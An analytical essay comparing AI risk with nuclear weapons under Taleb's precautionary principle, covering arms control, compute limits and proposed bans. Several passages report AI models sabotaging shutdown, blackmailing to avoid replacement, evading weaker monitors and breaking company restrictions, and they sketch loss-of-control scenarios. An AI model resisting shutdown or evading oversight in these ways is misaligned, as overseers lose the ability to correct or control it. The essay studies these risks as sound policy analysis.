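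Bhide, in *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024), thinks AI resembles telephones and vaccines more than nuclear weapons, because people develop and adopt technologies gradually. Slow change would help, since it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. Businesses have often been slow to reorganize around AI, but AI's abilities have grown quickly since Bhide wrote. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If society adapts at its old pace while the technology improves quickly, it may have less time to correct mistakes than it had with the telephone.

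### Whether AI is more like nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a sudden nuclear attack. They think the comparison to an attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking that made the early arms race so dangerous. According to CISAC's summary of their view, AI is a disruption to global systems that looks more like the "uncertain and complex cascades of a nuclear winter".

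They argue that the disruption has already begun. AI-written disinformation makes people distrust one another, social media algorithms divide them, and large amounts of fake media weaken democracy. Each change can make the next one worse. For instance, people who no longer trust the news may also ignore a correction.

This fits the ruin test better than the picture of a single strike because it focuses on the connections through which harm spreads. Its weakness is in the examples. During the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the algorithm on some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological order. Three months later, those users were no less polarized. Social media may still cause harm, but the result shows how hard it is to trace a social cascade. Nobody has a figure for how much distrust a society can absorb, whereas scientists can calculate how much sunlight a given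 amount of soot blocks.

A slow cascade is also easier to interrupt than a nuclear winter. People can change a law, withdraw a product or learn to doubt a video, whereas nobody can bring soot down from the stratosphere. People could lose the ability to respond in these ways over time, but Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack would need evidence of that loss to show that disruption would lead to ruin.

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons on other grounds, arguing that they can be useful even when the technologies differ. Researchers can adapt nuclear ideas to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which countries would hold back from a bid for AI supremacy because rivals could sabotage it. Nuclear history also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the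 Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Because governments once seriously discussed such a plan, equally ambitious proposals for AI sound less absurd.

Hatz argues that even a failed comparison can teach something, as when the difficulty of inspecting software led researchers to concentrate on chips. Hatz is right, but such lessons don't show whether the verdict on nuclear weapons carries over to AI. Hendrycks's proposal could make sense even if AI endangered only the balance of power, and the failure of the 1946 plan is instructive whether or not AI could end civilization. Hatz also reports several scholars' warning that nuclear history is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

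### Why some writers think AI is worse than the bomb

Other writers accept that AI and nuclear weapons are different but think the differences make AI more dangerous. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2023 that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help make stronger versions of itself. People who hold this view often add that bombs can't copy themselves or make plans.

The point about copying is partly right. If a model's files take up a terabyte, a gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in a little over two hours, while a warhead has to be physically moved. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who found that spies reached even the Manhattan Project and concluded that similar secrecy would not keep AI ideas from rivals for long. But a copied model does nothing until someone runs it, and the most capable models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so a thief could not run one on an ordinary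 laptop.

An AI system's ability to plan matters more for whether a loss can be reversed. Soot eventually falls out of the stratosphere whatever people do, and a dismantled warhead stays dismantled. An AI system pursuing a goal might work around the people trying to stop it, for example by hiding its actions or moving to other computers. The survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild in terrible conditions, but nothing would be deliberately working against them. If capable AI systems did work against people, recovery might be impossible even with harvests and cities intact.

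AI self-improvement and nuclear escalation follow similar arithmetic. Suppose each improvement in AI makes possible another *m* times as large. If *m* is 0.5, all the later improvements together only equal the first. If *m* stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last until chips, electricity or time for experiments run short. A small change in *m* could therefore make a large difference, and researchers disagree about its value. The similarity does not mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

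These arguments address how bad and how lasting a disaster could be, but not how likely it is. The evidence on likelihood is stronger for a nuclear disaster than for an AI one, because thousands of nuclear weapons exist and are known to work.

### How AI itself could do global harm

Cyberattacks are the most familiar way for software to do damage in many countries at once. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread on its own to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered a crucial set of records only because a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the program arrived.

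AI makes such attacks easier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in an operation against about thirty organizations, and broken into a few of them. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, told Rodriguez that the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI will probably be in cyberwarfare. Programs can attack and respond in fractions of a second, without having to move fuel and troops as armies do. Scharre doubts that governments will ban autonomous weapons but thinks "circuit breakers" are vital. Stock exchanges use these to halt trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no equivalent authority that can halt a war.

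The harm from a cyberattack could clearly be systemic, but it is harder to see how it would be ruin. Maersk was running again within days of being attacked, and defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Damage to power grids would last much longer, because large transformers can take years to replace, and a long blackout could kill many people. But crops would still get sunlight, unlike in a nuclear winter, and engineers would still know how to rebuild the grid.

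Dependence on a few models could turn an ordinary fault into a worldwide one. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI model that has a 1% chance of a crippling failure each year. If every company has its own model and the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year. If they all use the same model, all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average is ten a year in both cases, but sharing a model creates a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are much more likely.

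Using several different models would make it less likely that every company is affected at once. If four independent models each served 250 companies, the chance of at least one failing in a year would rise to about 4%, but the chance of all four failing in the same year would be one in 100 million. Real models are less independent than this, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others.

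A small version of this has already happened without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of the computers were working again within about a week. AI may become much harder to remove than a bad update. Patel doubts that large technology companies could keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, because he thinks AI will be part of how they build and run everything. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce in business, government and the armed forces within twenty years. If he is right, a general failure would resemble the sudden loss of nearly all workers more than a computer crash. Recovery would then depend on whether people had kept the skills to do the work themselves.

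AI might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The disease would then spread the harm, much as soot would after a nuclear war, and Taleb says pandemics have fatter tails than even wars do. Horowitz and Kahn think it is uncertain whether this danger is real. They point out that more physics PhDs would also help countries build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes many years to train and can work in only one place at a time, while an AI system can run in many.

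Patel worries more about permanent dictatorship. He estimates that a government could use AI to watch all roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, and that the price could fall by a factor of ten each year. He also points out that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because border guards would not shoot. A dictator with obedient AI soldiers would not depend on human guards, which would remove one of the usual ways that dictatorships end. Such a regime would be ruin only if it, or several like it, controlled the whole world and never fell. A dictatorship in one country would be a local harm, however terrible for the people living there.

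Researchers at MIRI worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Such systems would need goals that conflict with what people want, enough skill to get around human oversight, a way to keep running, and control over things that people can't live without.

Researchers have seen some of this behavior in experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 out of 100 trials it sabotaged the shutdown program instead. The same year, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Games run by Max Tegmark and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems often fail to catch stronger ones. The researchers set up these situations to provoke bad behavior, so the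 results show that it is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

Automated AI research would not harm anyone by itself, but it could make a loss of control more likely. If AI systems design their successors, people have less time to test each generation and may not understand the changes. Automated research could also give one company or government the overwhelming lead that Patel treats as an exception. This automation had already begun by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, though people still decided what to build.

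A lasting loss of control to AI is the clearest case that could meet both parts of the ruin test. Such a loss would be permanent by definition, whereas permanence is the hardest part to show for nuclear war. It remains uncertain whether AI systems would ever have both the ability and the inclination to take control.

Taleb and colleagues propose a rule that would require AI developers to show with near-certainty that people will keep control, and developers can't yet show that for systems much more capable than today's. Someone who first wants a detailed account of how the disaster would happen has more reason to doubt the danger from AI than the danger from nuclear war. Under either standard, the verdict depends on evidence about AI, and the comparison with nuclear weapons adds very little to that evidence.

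### What Taleb and Read have said about AI

Taleb himself does not think AI calls for the precautionary principle. In *Meditations on Extremistan*, a September 2024 interview with Joseph Walker, he said he saw no sign that AI would reproduce itself, "given a robot cannot climb stairs", and thought people could simply turn off their computers. He also found it strange that people who had dismissed the threat from genetically modified crops were now obsessed with AI.

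Walker replied that AI would not need robots at first. If it could automate AI research, it could make itself smarter and then solve problems such as robotics. Taleb answered, "Let's see if it can do that." Pressed on what should happen if it could, he said, "Then you put constraints." He would not restrict research in advance. He explained that in his 2014 paper he had opposed releasing modified crops into nature, not studying them in a laboratory.

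Removing software is much harder than turning off one computer when hospitals and banks depend on the software and it runs in many data centers, or when other people have already made copies. Even a simple program can be hard to remove. The Conficker worm of 2008 was still infecting computers ten years later. The line between research and release is also less clear for AI than for crops, because an AI system that does research inside a company is already in use.

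Taleb's advice to wait is also in tension with what he has said about other risks. He told Ferriss that nobody should board a plane if there is doubt about the pilot, and that governments had been far too slow to act on COVID. "If you must panic, panic early," he said. One difference is that COVID was already spreading from person to person, whereas in 2024 Taleb saw no way for AI to spread. That is a consistent reason to treat the two risks differently, but it depends on a judgment about what AI can do.

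Later events have weakened part of that judgment. Taleb told Walker that language models repeat the consensus, so producing real insights goes against their design. His example was asking ChatGPT whom the diplomat Carathéodory represented at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. It guessed Greece from the name, but Carathéodory represented the Ottoman Empire. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which they could not have done by repeating the consensus. AI also now does part of the research on its own successors, so the condition under which Taleb would accept constraints is much closer to being met than it was in 2024.

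His more recent warnings are about financial risk. In February 2026 he said that the rise in AI stocks depended on too few companies and that investors were underestimating the chance of extreme losses, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. Such losses would threaten investors and perhaps the economy, but not the survival of humanity.

In *What is to be done?*, Taleb's co-author Rupert Read also doubts that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence, and thinks today's systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba. Yet Read is more worried about AI than Taleb is, and expects it to speed up existing dangers, including disinformation, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and accidental nuclear war. If Read is right, AI could contribute to ruin without becoming intelligent enough to escape human control.

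## What the precautionary principle would ask of bombs and of AI

Suppose that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both meet the ruin test. Taleb and colleagues advise people who face such a threat to cut back or stop any activity that creates it. People can also put up barriers to keep a failure from spreading. But they warn against adding a new intervention to counter the threat, because its side effects may create another risk of ruin.

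### Disarmament and deterrence

For nuclear weapons, this advice seems to imply disarmament, since a dismantled warhead cannot burn a city. It also makes missile defenses look doubtful, because a rival may respond by building more missiles.

Defenders of deterrence reply that fear of nuclear war may have prevented another world war, so dismantling the warheads could make one more likely. A conventional world war would probably not be ruin, but it could become nuclear, because countries would still know how to build a bomb. Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly. In a crisis, each would fear that a rival might finish first.

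Even if disarmament made nuclear war more likely, it could still lower the risk of ruin:

yearly risk of ruin = yearly chance of nuclear war × chance that the war ends in ruin

A war fought after disarmament, with a few hastily built bombs, would burn far fewer cities than a war with today's arsenals. If disarmament cut the chance that a nuclear war ends in ruin to a fiftieth of what it is now, it would lower the yearly risk of ruin as long as it made nuclear war less than fifty times as likely. Deep cuts that left each country a few well-protected weapons would be easier to justify than complete disarmament, because they would keep much of the deterrence.

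The 2014 rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action, but with existing arsenals it is unclear who that is. Supporters of disarmament can say that the risky action is keeping thousands of warheads ready, while opponents can say it is dismantling deterrence. Taleb and colleagues don't settle this. They evidently regard some armed forces as a sensible precaution, since they mock the idea that a day without war shows "we don't need an army", but an ordinary army can't cause a nuclear winter.

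The rule is much clearer about new weapons. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the United States, China and Russia were seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. The rule would require these governments to show with near-certainty that such weapons would not lead to a general nuclear war, which none of them could do.

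### When stopping could also end in ruin

Taleb and colleagues want people to change their options until none of the options can lead to ruin. When every option carries some risk of ruin, their rule gives a government no reason to prefer the smaller risk, because an infinite loss multiplied by 1% is no larger than an infinite loss multiplied by 0.01%.

A country that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued would face this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

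Whether it would help for one country to stop alone depends on which kind of ruin people fear. Suppose American AI companies have a 5% chance of permanently losing control of their systems, Chinese companies have the same chance, and the two are independent. The total risk is 9.75%. If the Americans stop and nothing changes in China, it falls to 5%. Stopping would raise the total only if the Chinese companies' risk almost doubled, and their risk might fall because they would no longer be in a race. The argument for continuing is stronger if the danger is a permanent world dictatorship, since a country that stopped might let a dictatorship gain an overwhelming lead.

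If all the leading countries stopped together, they would avoid the dilemma. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has urged its readers to support talks between the United States and China on moderating the speed of AI development. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in a paper for NIPP, an American defense think tank, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, citing Soviet behavior in the Cold War as a precedent. The Soviet Union did build a radar that broke one treaty, but under another it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched.

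AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly show whether an AI model is dangerous.

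Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It said earlier arms control systems took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Whether infinite harm proves too much

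A wider problem with treating ruin as infinitely bad is that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be enough to forbid something. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, opponents went to court, fearing it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without creating such a black hole, but they couldn't prove that the chance was zero.

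Taleb and colleagues don't apply the precautionary principle to the kinds of risk that life has long survived, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life on Earth. They also don't apply it to the Loch Ness monster, which nobody has proved not to exist, since it could do no harm beyond the lake.

These are good answers about noses and monsters, and the cosmic-ray record supports a similar answer about the collider. They don't help with technologies that have no such record, the ones the precautionary principle is meant for. Someone has to decide how small a risk of ruin from AI or nuclear weapons is small enough, and then probabilities matter again. Taleb and colleagues make this harder for themselves by arguing that even if the probability is expected to be zero, any uncertainty about it still implies an infinite loss.

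A better solution is to give up the infinity. Another reader of Gelman's blog argued that ruin only prevents further gains, so the loss is finite if the possible gains are. Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, for example, is enormous but finite:

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss if extinction is infinitely bad | Expected loss if it costs 500 trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | 500 billion lives |
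| 1 in a million | Infinite | 500 million lives |
| 1 in 100 billion billion | Infinite | Far less than one life |

With a finite loss, people can still take extinction extremely seriously without giving up everything that carries an imaginable risk of it.

People can also limit the total risk from repeated exposure. A government might, for example, require the risk of ruin from any one technology to stay below 1% over a thousand years, which allows about 1 in 100,000 a year. The earlier illustration of nuclear war gave yearly risks of 1.5 in 100,000 on the low assumption and 75 in 100,000 on the high one. If those figures are roughly right, the risk from present arsenals exceeds this limit, though only narrowly on the low assumption.

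The writer Alan Forrester, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, makes a different objection in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations). He argues that the rule treats present knowledge as basically safe, although that knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilization. In his view, refusing a new technology is dangerous too, because people can only find and correct such mistakes by learning faster.

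Forrester is right that doing nothing isn't automatically safe, but that doesn't show that any particular technology makes the world safer. Waiting also carries little risk if the other dangers are natural. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year, which is less than 0.006% over fifty years. Forrester's objection is stronger when the dangers are ones people have created, such as engineered pandemics, if AI would do more to prevent them than to cause them.

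### What the benefits should count for

Under the strict rule, no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. When supporters of genetically modified crops pointed to world hunger, Taleb and colleagues compared them to people who recommend Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They argued more convincingly against golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by pointing out that there were safer ways to provide the vitamin. That argument works only when a safer alternative exists.

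Nuclear weapons offer deterrence and almost nothing else, while AI has uses throughout civilian life. Amodei hopes AI will help cure major diseases. Even Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, hopes AI will lead to "medical breakthroughs".

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Even counting only people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The wide benefits of AI are therefore a good reason not to delay it needlessly, but a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify the delay.

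Some benefits reduce the risk of ruin. Deterrence may prevent a ruinous war, and AI may help people stop a pandemic. Even someone who follows the strict rule should count these benefits, but not benefits such as cheaper software or a military advantage in a small war.

Gelman would prefer to express the principle in terms of tradeoffs, because people who demand near-certainty tend to examine only one side of a bet. But he agrees with Taleb and colleagues that risks which could harm everyone at once deserve different treatment from risks such as car crashes. His approach keeps the most useful part of their argument and allows people to compare two dangerous options.

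### How nuclear winter affected policy

Robock and colleagues write that the prospect of nuclear winter helped motivate Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the nuclear arms race and declare in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war.

Statements by both leaders support this. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev called the research on nuclear winter a great stimulus to act. Reagan told *The New York Times* in February 1985 that, according to many reputable scientists, a nuclear war might have no winner because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it.

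Reagan had already said in April 1982, before the first nuclear winter study appeared, that nobody could win a nuclear war. Gorbachev also had a struggling economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but told Congress that this supported its existing policies, including missile defense. The evidence suggests that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened fears the two leaders already had, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they would have kept their arsenals otherwise.

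Robock and colleagues report that some nuclear strategists don't want too much attention paid to the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, because rivals might conclude that the United States would hold back its weapons for fear of damaging the climate. The worry is reasonable, since a threat deters only if others believe it, but it is also a reason to prefer a smaller arsenal, which a government could use without causing a famine at home.

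### How many weapons would be safe

In 1983, Sagan suggested that governments cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic disaster, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger, a founder of ALLFED, proposed a stricter limit in 2018. They imagined a country that attacked first and suffered no retaliation, and asked how many weapons it could use before the effects on climate and food did unacceptable harm to its own people. They concluded that no country should have more than about 100 nuclear weapons, which they thought would still be enough for deterrence.

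Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have more than 100 warheads. If those seven cut to 100 each and Israel and North Korea kept what they have, the world's total would fall from 12,187 to 850.

Even 850 might be too many, because the danger depends on the size of the bombs, their targets and how cities burn. Suppose governments wanted to keep global cooling below 0.5°C, which corresponds to about 1.9 Tg of soot. If 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on cities produce 5 Tg, the limit for the whole world is about 37 such bombs. Under the low Los Alamos estimate, the limit is about 840. Until researchers settle how cities burn, a cautious government would have to choose a number near the bottom of this range.

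A low limit would also make cheating matter more. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly matter in a country that has 5,000, but under a limit of 100 for every country, they would increase an arsenal by half. Inspections would have to be much better than the ones that ended with New START.

A cap of this kind would fit the 2014 paper well, because Taleb and colleagues accept nuclear power only in quantities small enough to keep the danger local. With a low enough cap on weapons, a war could still kill millions of people, but its smoke would no longer threaten every country's harvest.

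### Whether AI has a safe quantity

The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" if training them took more than 10^25 calculations, though the law uses that term more broadly than the ruin test does. A draft American safety bill uses the same threshold to identify leading models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies too, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

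A compute threshold can help regulators decide which models to examine, but nobody has shown that every model below it is safe. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, developers could reach the same ability after three years with a twenty-seventh of the compute. The threshold would have to keep falling, whereas the amount of sunlight a teragram of soot blocks does not change from year to year.

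The number of AI systems is an even poorer guide to danger than the number of bombs. One bomb can't cause a nuclear winter, but one sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself. A million copies of a weak chatbot might do no serious harm. A safe limit for AI would therefore have to apply to what a system can do, but developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after training it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

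In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which governments would act to stop a rival's bid for AI supremacy. Governments might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks, then bomb the rival's data centers if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the situation, because data centers are easy to attack. They want governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond and by building data centers away from cities.

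Critics point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas this plan threatens to attack a project that may only look dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments can't reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence, since a breakthrough in methods may not require a new data center. A government might strike too late, or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Sabotage might also delay a rival by only a few months if it kept copies of its model elsewhere.

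The mutual sabotage plan would not satisfy the precautionary principle. Companies would keep developing AI, and governments would add a standing threat to attack one another, which is the sort of intervention Taleb and colleagues warn against. Because the most likely targets are in the United States and China, an attack could also start a nuclear war. Mutual sabotage might still be better than an unrestrained race, but judging that requires comparing probabilities, which the strict rule doesn't allow.

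### Slowing development down

Amodei argues that careful developers can reduce the risk of disaster from AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. His November 2026 proposal for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and rules for the overall pace of development. Under it, the government could block training it considered too risky.

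The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to help build a more capable one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

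The benefit of a wait depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company builds one every 90 days and each carries a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control. Over ten years, the total risk is about 33%. If a wait delayed every new model by its full length, a 14-day wait would lower that risk to about 30%, and a 75-day wait to about 20%. The real effect could be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. It could also be larger if researchers used the time to make each model safer.

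The plan resembles the barriers that Taleb and colleagues recommend, since a waiting period interrupts a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. But it would satisfy their rule only if governments blocked every model that wasn't nearly certain to be safe. Amodei doesn't propose that standard. He writes that people can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

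### Banning superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

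The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that current safeguards can fail, but it is not an example of ruin, because the company eventually discovered the breach. Sanders has also compared the possible harm to Chernobyl and to a global pandemic, though only the pandemic is systemic.

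The bill follows the 2014 advice more closely than the other proposals. It would remove the dangerous activity and require developers to submit their plans in advance and get approval before releasing a model to the public. To satisfy the principle fully, the new department would also have to demand near-certainty of safety before allowing advanced development to resume.

The bill's wording may be too broad, however, because it bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors say current models can do this, so the bill could outlaw systems that many people already use. A supporter of the strict rule might accept that, but anyone who weighs benefits would want a narrower law.

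Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The bill would leave most uses of AI alone and target the process most likely to make progress too fast to control. Lawmakers would first need to define the term, because the original bill mentions it only once and never defines it. They would also have to decide how much AI may help in building better AI.

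An American ban would not remove the risk by itself if development continued abroad. Sanders and Casar recognize this and want the United States to seek a worldwide ban, which would satisfy the precautionary principle if governments could verify it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how difficult it could be to reach such a ban. According to Robock and colleagues, 100 countries have joined the treaty, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has. A ban on superintelligence would be similarly weak if no country that joined had a company capable of building it.
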